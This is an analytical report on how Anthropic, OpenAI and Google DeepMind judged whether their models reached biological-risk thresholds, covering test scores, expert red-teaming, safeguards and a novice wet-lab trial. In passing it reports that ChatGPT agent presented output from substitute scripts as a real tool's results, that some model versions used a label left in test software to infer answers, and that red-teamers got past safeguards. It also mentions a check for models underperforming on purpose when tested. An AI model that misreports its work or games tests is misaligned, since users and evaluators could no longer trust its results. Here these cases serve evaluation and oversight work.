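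The February decision fits this account less well. Anthropic had admitted that it could not rule out ASL-3 from Sonnet 3.7's virology score alone, which was 69.7% on an earlier version of the test. (That score isn't comparable with the May results. Sonnet 4 got 0.55 and 0.635 in May, which Anthropic called slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, so the tasks or the scoring must have changed.) Sonnet 3.7's uplift of 2.1 was also not far below 2.8, and one Anthropic employee who used the model scored 91% in the planning trial. Even so, Anthropic judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. It put a good deal of weight on the fact that no participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

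As with Sonnet 3.7 three months earlier, nobody using Opus 4 produced a plan without critical failures, but this time Anthropic did not find that reassuring enough. This was probably because Opus 4 scored higher and worried the red-teamers more. Sonnet 3.7 had also shown less sign of a jump in capability, since it performed about as well as its predecessor in the planning trial.

Timing may also have influenced the decisions. The ASL-3 safeguards were not ready in February. If Anthropic had concluded then that it couldn't rule out ASL-3, its policy would have required it to put equally strong interim measures in place or not release the model. By May the safeguards existed, so caution was much easier. Anthropic has not said that this influenced either decision, and the test results are enough to explain the change. But the policy set no numerical margin for "sufficiently far", which left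 room for timing to affect the judgment.

The case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was weaker than the case for caution with Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, so neither task ruled out ASL-3. Its score in the planning trial came from an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The best evidence for ASL-2 was Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed similarly to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic planned more tests of Sonnet 4 but did not expect them to change the outcome.

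Anthropic also had to check that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level for models that could help state weapons programmes. Opus 4 looked much like its predecessor here, scoring 0.45 on the questions about engineering harmless organisms, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. All three models fell clearly below the lower threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, and an outside expert who spent two days with Opus 4 found no overall advance. Some of this evidence was weak, because Anthropic had no clear pass mark for the engineering questions and models could answer some of the computational tasks from published literature instead of doing the analysis. Still, the evidence suggests that Opus 4 had improved more at helping novices than at helping experts.

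### A decision made before the testing was finished

Anthropic began preparing the safeguards before it had these results. In February, it wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice running them. Earlier in May, while the company was still finishing the work, Kaplan told Perrigo that it was trying to be "proactively prepared" and did not want to disrupt customers.

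Anthropic had already chosen caution, so it didn't need the test results to justify building the safeguards. At the end of testing, it had no good enough reason to change course. This makes it harder to say how much any one result mattered. If Opus 4 had scored like Sonnet 4, Anthropic might still have launched it under ASL-3 to get practice with the safeguards.

Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of whether it had to use the higher safety standard. Its announcement said the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" by using a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But the policy in force at the time required the higher standard for any model that the company couldn't show was far enough below the threshold. The accounts are consistent if events happened in the order Anthropic described, because the higher standard would have been voluntary during testing and compulsory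 once the company concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed what the ASL-3 security measures had to withstand. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An amended footnote now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. This made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it. The amendment did not change the CBRN-3 threshold, so it does not affect whether Opus 4 had reached it. As Perrigo pointed out, Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying with the policy.

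At launch, Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards or could go back to ASL-2. It warned that such judgments take longer as models approach a threshold. In September 2025, it was still using the classifiers on the Opus 4 family, and on no other models.

To remove the safeguards under the policy, Anthropic would have had to make the case that it could not make in May. Repeating the planning trial at the same size would not have been enough. If the true uplift was exactly 2.53 and the "±13%" was a standard deviation, then by the author's calculation Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, more than ten times as many as it had, to expect the whole confidence interval to fall below 2.8.

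## ChatGPT agent, July 2025, and OpenAI's later models

Two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI similarly chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, but with less evidence. Anthropic had compared people using Claude Opus 4 with people using only the internet, while OpenAI published no such comparison for ChatGPT agent with its safeguards off. On most tests, the agent also did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had kept below High in April.

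### From "on the cusp" to High

OpenAI released o3 just after revising its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and found the model below the High threshold. OpenAI thought o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it considered the risk limited because such experts already know so much. It also warned that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon.

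On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast that upcoming models would reach High and rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It conceded that the company's assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, although it had already put early versions of the new safeguards on that model. The company also said it was investing in wet-lab trials in which novices would attempt harmless stand-in tasks.

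OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High designation on 17 July, a step that NTI's *Risky Business* called significant. OpenAI explained that the agent was an incremental improvement on models already close to the threshold. It argued that each recent gain might look minor, but several together could move a model past the threshold.

The threshold's fixed 2021 baseline is meant to guard against that danger, but the argument doesn't establish where the threshold lies. If o3 was just below it and the agent was possibly just above, the agent should have been able to do something dangerous that o3 could not. The test results give a fairly narrow answer about what that was.

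### How the agent compared with o3

OpenAI plotted most of its scores in charts and compared them with human baselines in the text. It ran the first four tests in the table, and SecureBio ran the rest. The o3 results for fragment design and part of the tacit-knowledge comparison come from OpenAI's August system card for GPT-5.

| Test | Baseline | o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a weapon | None stated | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
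| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average human 40% | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | 43% in April, revised down in July | Below 42%, but the highest score in July |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80%; still ranked first in August | Between 63% and 80% |
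| VCT, 10 control questions and 15 hard ones | "Hard" means o3 was right in 3 runs of 10 or fewer | Controls right, hard ones usually wrong | Controls right, hard ones wrong |
| Two other SecureBio laboratory tests, 20 questions in all | None stated | Higher | Lower, after an apparent change to the product |
| World-Class Biology, 10 literature questions | None stated | 1.5 right on average | 4 right |
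| DNA fragment design | None stated | Perfect | Perfect in nearly every run |

The agent ranked first on only one of OpenAI's own tests, ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find a planted error in a laboratory protocol. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for o3 with web browsing, just above the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. By July, OpenAI had done more to stop models from looking up the answers, which lowered o3's score and put the agent first with less than 42%. These differences are too small to mean much, because a test of 108 questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way from the chance selection of questions alone.

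The tacit-knowledge test is harder to dismiss. Every model in the July comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none matched the consensus score, which is based on the experts' most common answer to each question. A novice working alone has neither an expert nor a panel to consult, so the comparison with individual experts seems closer to the risk OpenAI was worried about. However, o3 had also beaten the 80th-percentile expert in April.

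OpenAI did not say in July which of these baselines it used as "indicative thresholds", the preset scores that signal a model may have reached High, so outsiders couldn't tell which results had counted towards the decision. The documentation of individual tests also had gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared system cards with a reporting standard called STREAM and found that the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA.

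### Where the agent was better

The agent's clearest gains were in finding and combining published information. Eight members of SecureBio tried the agent without its refusal training. They found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that needed little searching and better on tasks that needed more. They thought this improvement gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

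For the World-Class Biology evaluation, SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough literature search, some of them answerable only from a single publication. ChatGPT agent got four right. If it had been no better than o3, it would have scored four or more about one time in twenty, so the improvement is probably real. But SecureBio chose the questions to look for this kind of improvement, so the result doesn't show a general advance in biology.

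Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. It gave more accurate citations than earlier models, and users could combine background, experimental design and practical help in a single request. It partly succeeded at a computer-based task about obtaining a pathogen, and got past an error that usually stopped earlier models. It did worse with specialist software. When it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

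Novices could already search the same literature in 2021, the threshold's baseline year. A tool that finds information faster therefore counts as meaningful help only if novices would otherwise have missed the information or given up. SecureBio's questions suggest that some facts are hard enough to find for this to happen, but they don't show how often a novice would need those facts or recognise them.

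### What stood in for a trial

OpenAI mostly relied on expert opinion to judge how much the agent would help a novice. The seven biosecurity experts who tested it rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It performed on average like a subject specialist on knowledge questions, but was weaker on tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches.

The experts thought the agent could significantly help users, particularly graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who have laboratory experience and the judgment to notice mistakes. An undergraduate would still need practical skills. The experts were therefore most confident that the agent could help people who already knew more than the novices described in OpenAI's threshold.

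The experts also found errors that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months and cost thousands of dollars. These errors offer limited reassurance, because OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would have to use a model persistently for weeks or months, and its threshold has no time limit. The experts thought the real danger was a novice with resources who was willing to keep going.

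OpenAI ran one controlled trial with novices, but it tested the agent with its safeguards on. The participants were contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering other than biology. After spending at least a day getting used to the agent, they took two one-hour quizzes about producing known biological threats, one on a toxin and one on a bacterium. They could use the agent for one quiz, while for the other they had search engines and other resources but no language model.

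On the toxin quiz, the 48 people with the agent averaged 50.5% and the 38 without it averaged 44.7%. On the bacterium quiz, the 33 people with the agent averaged 36.9% and the 48 without it averaged 37.8%. OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect (a gap of 0.6 standard deviations) and concluded that the agent had no effect that large.

The statistical test OpenAI reported doesn't directly rule out a large effect, because it tested only whether the effect was larger than 0.6. It gave p-values of 0.95 for the toxin quiz and 0.99 for the bacterium quiz, so the reverse test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, gives about 0.05 and 0.01. The results therefore support OpenAI's conclusion well for the bacterium quiz but only barely for the toxin quiz. For the toxin quiz, the published averages imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +15 percentage points, so a moderate benefit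 remains possible.

OpenAI cited the trial as some reassurance that novices could not easily get dangerous help from the released product, and the trial is useful for that purpose. It is not evidence against the High designation, because a dangerous model behind effective filters could produce the same scores. It also cannot show that the filters were responsible for those scores, since a model with nothing useful to offer would also have produced them. To distinguish these possibilities, OpenAI would have needed a third group using the agent without safeguards.

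Red-teamers with relevant doctorates had more success against the safeguards. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions while testing early versions of the protections, and 16 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI then fixed the gaps or decided on review that the content was permissible.

### The reasons and the decision procedure

Two OpenAI researchers, Boaz Barak and Keren Gu, publicly defended the decision. In a post reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Barak answered the objection that models only provide what people could find with a search engine, saying this might once have been true but no longer was. According to Fortune, OpenAI argued that an agent without mitigations could "narrow that knowledge gap" and offer advice closer to a specialist's.

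OpenAI's evidence supports the point about specialist advice fairly well, because outside experts had tried the agent and reached that view. Testing Barak's claim about search engines required comparing people who had the agent with people who didn't. OpenAI's 2024 study made this kind of comparison with GPT-4, but it was too small to be conclusive. Anthropic's planning trial supports Barak's claim better, though it didn't test an OpenAI model and measured only written plans.

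The formal decision went through the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from across OpenAI. They work from a Capabilities Report, which contains the automated test results and any doubts about them. The Preparedness Framework gives only examples of what the group can do next, so the group was free to recommend treating a model as High while it was still unclear whether the model met that threshold, even though this option is not listed.

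After a High finding, OpenAI has to show before release that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, instead of arguing that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a second report on those safeguards before the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

The framework sets no probability or confidence level for any of these findings. It calls for tests with high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses), but does not specify which error the group should worry about more. In July the group evidently worried more about a miss, although in April it had apparently been willing to accept that risk with a model of similar ability.

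### GPT-5 made the designation hard to reverse

In August 2025 OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High. This makes the earlier decision on o3 look odd, because the two models had similar biology results. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% on the VCT and o3 scored 42.0%, compared with 22.6% for human experts. On a test about human pathogens, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% and o3 scored 58.3%. On World-Class Biology, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better, with 47.6% against 44.1%, and the two models performed almost identically on a long virology design task.

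OpenAI had added TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about errors in 52 laboratory protocols that experts had written from their own work. The questions were not available online, which made it harder for a model to answer from memory or by searching. On this test, gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3.

Within four months, OpenAI had rated o3 below High and ChatGPT agent High, although the agent was no stronger in biology overall. Either o3 should have been rated High too, or OpenAI had become less willing to accept uncertainty. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, complained in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful uplift.

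It seems more likely that OpenAI's tolerance for uncertainty changed. In April, a High designation would have required safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. By July it had them all running, and extending them to another model was much easier. OpenAI has not given this as a reason, and the agent's better retrieval also gave OpenAI some new evidence. But retrieval can't explain the decision on GPT-5, which SecureBio found broadly similar to o3.

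OpenAI had applied the High designation to ChatGPT agent as an exceptional precaution. By 2026 the company had extended it well beyond its most powerful products, including to models used for ordinary conversations. The news feed TokenFeed reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast everyday models to receive it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company replaced that model in ChatGPT in August with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and treated both as High. The change included a new default model for free users.

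The underlying policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had not changed much. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to meet new legal requirements, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks.

### How much still supports High

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and again treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. By then the company was publishing a threshold for each of its four tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each test because Astra refused many of the questions. The second score counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper limit on what the model might have scored.

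| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above their thresholds, but the tacit-knowledge test was above its threshold only after an adjustment for refusals. Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions, and OpenAI assumed it could have answered all of them correctly, which raised its score from 63.3% to 90.0%. This is sensible for a company trying not to underestimate a model, but it is a weak basis for claiming that the model has the ability.

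OpenAI also thinks the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish between models, and it is considering retiring both. Without them, Astra passes one of the two remaining tests and fails the other. The virology test also does little to distinguish recent models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had.

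More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's strongest released model still scored slightly below the median expert on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in common protocols. It stayed below the threshold even with its refusals counted as correct. If ProtocolQA were a good rule-out test, that failure alone would be a reason to doubt the designation, but OpenAI did not treat it as one. This is understandable, because the model also outscored nearly all virologists on difficult troubleshooting, so ordinary protocols probably don't hold it back. Strict grading may explain part of the low ProtocolQA score.

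These tests show that OpenAI still lacks a convincing reason to call Astra safe without safeguards, roughly its position in July 2025, but they can't show that Astra would enable a novice to make a weapon. The company wrote that further wet-lab studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It listed previous wet-lab studies among its evidence but didn't give their results alongside the test scores, and it didn't say how small an effect would justify lowering the designation. Hong and colleagues had published their null result in February 2026, and OpenAI kept the High designation in both August and September.

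### Ruling out Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is above High, covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. It also covers a model that, when connected to tools and equipment, could engineer or synthesise a regulated or new threat from start to finish without human intervention. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, a much stricter requirement than for High.

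The evidence on ChatGPT agent came from specialists at Signature Science, who designed scenarios and tried to get its help with new biological threats. They judged that the agent summarised published research effectively but gave no significant uplift in designing anything new, feasible and dangerous. None of their sessions reached the Critical level.

By the time of Astra, OpenAI had moved to numerical tests of biological prediction. In four of them, the model had to forecast laboratory results, such as how a mutation would change a protein's activity or which mutations would appear as a bacterial virus evolved. Astra's best scores on three tests were 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical.

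Astra missed most of these thresholds by a wide margin, but OpenAI called them preliminary and admitted that they were difficult to set. To set thresholds for the three new tests, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on the protein-activity test, up from Sol's 0.30, but the two models scored the same on the test where Astra came closest to the threshold.

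OpenAI had good reason to replace its older tests. One test gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target, without saying that only one would. Astra scored 0.0% and Sol 7.6%, against a threshold of 30%. If a correct answer meant choosing just that protein, someone who knew there was only one would have averaged 20% by guessing. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out that there was only one from a label left in the test software. A score of zero on such a test is weak evidence about a model's skill in protein design.

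SecureBio saw more progress on practical work. Astra without its biology refusals reached 83% of the published performance when it rebuilt biological AI models from research papers, compared with 69% for Sol. The Astra versions were also the first models SecureBio had tested that produced usable protein designs within the task's limits. These results suggest that prediction scores may be a poor guide to what a model can do when given software and time, though they don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion.

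The bigger gap is that none of the four prediction tests measures whether a model could make a known, regulated threat without human help. A model that could do this would also qualify as Critical, even if it could not design new threats. OpenAI's case for ruling this out therefore depends on other evidence, or on the judgment that no model can yet carry out the physical work by itself.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has applied the precautionary standard at the Critical level too. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and it later classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. In biology, it has so far accepted low scores on preliminary tests as enough to rule out Critical capabilities.

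## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google took a similar precaution with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that explores several hypotheses in parallel before answering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the company could not rule out that the model had reached its critical level for help with CBRN weapons. Google did find that the model had reached a lower threshold, which serves as an early warning. In November it concluded that Deep Think had been below the critical level, but by then it had changed the definition of that level.

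### An alarm below the critical level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which dates from May 2024, sets critical capability levels (CCLs) at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" unless the developer takes measures against it. To set each level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so.

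In August 2025, Google's CBRN threshold, called Uplift Level 1, applied to any model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's "ability to cause a mass casualty event". The increase was relative to an attacker who used no generative AI. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, Google's did not include a number.

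When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the policy, it promised to test models often enough to have warning before any of them reached a critical level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the edition in force when Deep Think came out, sets an alert threshold for these "early warning evaluations". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that if a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the critical level. The company calls this margin a "safety buffer".

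Suppose every dangerous model would have a true ability of at least 80 on some scale, models gain up to 5 points between rounds of testing, and a test can understate a model's ability by up to 5 points. An alert threshold of 70 would then be low enough to flag models before they become dangerous. A model that scores 69 may have a true ability of 74, and its successors may reach 79 before Google tests again. A sudden gain of 15 points could take a model from below the threshold to past 80 before the next test, so Google also tests any model that looks like an exceptional advance.

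Google ran the full set of evaluations on Deep Think because of its "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models Google had already tested. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%.

### Which threshold the model reached

Google worded its CBRN finding in several ways. It wrote that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages to count as reaching the alert threshold. In its results table, Google put "More evaluation needed" for the CBRN critical capability level (CCL) and "CCL not reached" for every other entry in that column. In the safeguards section, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL.

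Google declared that the model had reached the early warning threshold but left open whether it had reached the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* nearly reversed this, reporting that the model had crossed "a critical threshold in some risk areas" and "may have reached" the early warning threshold.

In the same model card, Google reported that Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. But Deep Think solved only 3 of the 13 hardest hacking challenges in one set and 4 of 12 in another, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Google could therefore rule out the critical level even after a model had reached the alert threshold. For CBRN, it made a further judgment that its evidence was not good enough to do so.

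This also means that the alert came late. An alert threshold is useful because it gives a developer time to prepare while its models are still safely below the critical level. Google announced in a single document that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold and might already have passed the critical level. Google published no score for either threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved unusually fast or the gap between the two thresholds was too narrow.

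### Fifteen experts and no human trial

Google ran three kinds of CBRN tests itself. The simplest were multiple-choice questions, including an early version of SecureBio's VCT, three parts of LAB-Bench, and a set of biology and chemistry questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Deep Think beat the best earlier Gemini model on all of them. Google considers such knowledge necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so it used these tests to rule out the risk rather than to confirm it, and it did not publish pass marks for them.

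Google also asked Deep Think open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and specialists judged the answers. Google had no internal test of this kind for chemical weapons, though outside testers covered chemistry. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. In some areas they were potentially actionable, but they did not consistently get a user past all the steps Google considered bottlenecks.

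Google DeepMind said it declared the alert threshold reached mainly because of expert red-teaming, together with the model's general capabilities. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios from the position of someone with few resources. Google then asked them how much the model would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about an attacker's chances without the model, but they estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

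Google did not publish the experts' estimates. The experts disagreed about an attacker's chance of success without the model, which matters a good deal. For example, a model that tripled that chance would raise it from 0.1% to 0.3% under one expert's estimate and from 5% to 15% under another's. More than half of the experts were internal to Google.

Outside groups tested the model separately with their own methods and got mixed interim results. Deep Think planned better than its predecessors, and its answers were sometimes specific enough to act on, but they varied and occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice. These flaws are a real obstacle for the low-resourced attacker in Google's definition. Google released the model before this testing was complete.

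None of this evidence came from a trial comparing novices who used the model with people who had only the internet. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), an index from the previous month, listed no such trial for Google DeepMind, and the Deep Think card did not add one. The case therefore rested on question sets and expert review. That made it weaker than Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4, which at least included a small planning trial, and about as strong as OpenAI's for ChatGPT agent. The concerns of fifteen experts were enough to justify a warning, but they can't show whether someone with few resources would get substantially closer to a mass-casualty attack, which was the standard for the critical level.

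### Safeguards without a verdict

Google released Deep Think with safeguards it would otherwise have needed only if the model had reached the critical level. It added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers and limited how much each user could ask. An automated system reviewed usage afterwards and flagged possible misuse. Human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, checked the flagged cases and could have accounts disabled. Other teams kept trying to break through the safeguards.

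Reviewing conversations afterwards is slower than blocking them as they happen, but Google argued that it allows more powerful checks. It also pointed out that building a weapon takes a long time and would require many exchanges with the model, giving monitors many chances to notice. This is plausible for an attacker who needs constant guidance, but less reassuring for a more capable one who needs only one or two answers.

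For a model at this CBRN level, Google's framework recommends protecting the weights at the second of RAND's five security levels, and the company said its security already matched that. Google also wrote an internal safety case, an argument that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had identified. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before the launch.

Google's separate alert threshold made this easier to explain. A developer with only one threshold has to say whether an ambiguous model is above or below it, or treat the model as above it as a precaution, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done. Google could report a definite finding about the lower threshold, act on that finding, and continue to study the higher one. It also had less reason to explain away worrying results, because it is easier to admit that a model has reached an alert threshold than to admit that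 it is dangerous.

The drawback is that a developer in this position has less reason to settle the main question. Google wrote that "further study" was needed but didn't say what that study would involve, what result would clear the model, or when it would decide.

### How Google ruled the critical level out

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that Google had initially been unable to rule out the critical capability level (CCL) for Deep Think, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". Google published neither the analysis nor any new results for the model.

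Google replaced the definition between the two statements. Under the September 2025 framework, a model reaches the CBRN level if, in a set of chosen scenarios, it would help attackers with few or moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. Google did not say whether it had cleared Deep Think under the old definition or the new one.

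The new wording also covers attackers with medium resources, and it replaces a test of increased ability with one of expected harm. Suppose an attack has three difficult steps, and an unaided attacker has a 50% chance at each of the first two and a 1% chance at the third, for an overall chance of 0.25%. If a model makes the first two steps certain, the overall chance rises to 1%. That fourfold gain looks like a substantial increase in ability, which would meet the old definition. Whether it meets the new one depends on how many people try and how many would die. With one attempt a year, the model adds 75 expected deaths a year if a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and 7,500 if it would kill a million. Google has not published the level of expected harm it would call severe.

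A good argument for the change is that a model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge without making an attack much more likely, and the old definition gave little weight to whether the remaining steps would stop an attacker anyway. But the new definition depends on estimates of harm that Google calls "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. It is also much harder for outsiders to dispute an unpublished estimate of expected deaths than to dispute whether Deep Think's help was significant.

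The change in effect raised the alert threshold. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro, the next major model, had not reached even this threshold, which Deep Think had reached in August. Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, with a particularly large gain on cloning problems, and about the same on the VCT. Google DeepMind attributed this finding to the updated framework, which it described as better calibrated to real-world harm.

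| Model | Google's description of its CBRN answers | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Detailed technical knowledge; uplift in some stages of some routes to harm | Reached | Left open; ruled out by November |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not novel or complete enough | Not reached | Not reached |
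| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Highly accurate and actionable, but still not novel or complete enough for critical stages | Not reached | Not reached |

Google also gave less weight to saved time in November than in August, when time saved was one of two things it asked its experts to estimate. In November, testers again found that the model saved time, mostly by pulling public information together, but Google judged that this was not enough to cause severe additional harm. Its red-teamers now compared the model's help at each stage with a summary of what the internet alone provided, a more careful method than a general survey. Outside testers of chemical and biological risks reported that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes hindered them.

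The November report was also the first of these documents to draw on a human trial. Panoplia Laboratories had run a randomised wet-lab trial comparing novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded the trial. This description fits the 153-person trial that Hong and colleagues published three months later. Google counted the preliminary results among its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level but gave no figures, so readers couldn't judge how large an effect the trial could have detected. The participants had also used an older model than Gemini 3 Pro.

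Google's policy became stricter on paper in one respect. Google now stated as a general rule that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it will designate the model as having reached that level and apply safeguards. It also said it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. This rule is close to Anthropic's in May 2025, though Google did not publish the size of its margin.

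These formal changes made little difference to the safeguards. Google kept CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a precaution, although it had found both models below the alert threshold.

### A lower level for smaller risks

In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added another kind of threshold, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe, including CBRN risks. An alert threshold warns that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level marks a danger that itself calls for safeguards proportionate to the risk. Tracked levels may cover some models that the September definition left out, such as one that makes smaller attacks more likely.

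Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the model's CBRN abilities separately against the critical and tracked levels. It also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which could make a low score misleading. The CBRN assessment runs to about 12 pages, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, had said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company's models had not yet reached the critical level. King said that Google would not launch a model that was reaching it without appropriate safeguards.

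The 2026 framework gives Google a lot of discretion over how it responds when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan will usually involve safeguards, but Google may raise the threshold instead if it decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too low, but it means Google sets the threshold, interprets the alert and can change the threshold afterward.

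A model that reaches a tracked or critical level may still be acceptable for release, depending partly on what other developers have done. Google DeepMind considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. That may be true for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the company with the weakest safeguards would set the standard for the rest.

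## The 153-person laboratory trial and how much it should count

The wet-lab trial that Google cited in November 2025 was the largest public test yet of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Anthropic had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 a month before the first session, and OpenAI and Google made their decisions on ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think while the trial was running. None of the three companies had the results when it decided, because Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026. Novices with language models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

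### Thirty-nine sessions with little guidance

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. They then worked independently in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

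Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. The researchers set a goal for each task, and participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

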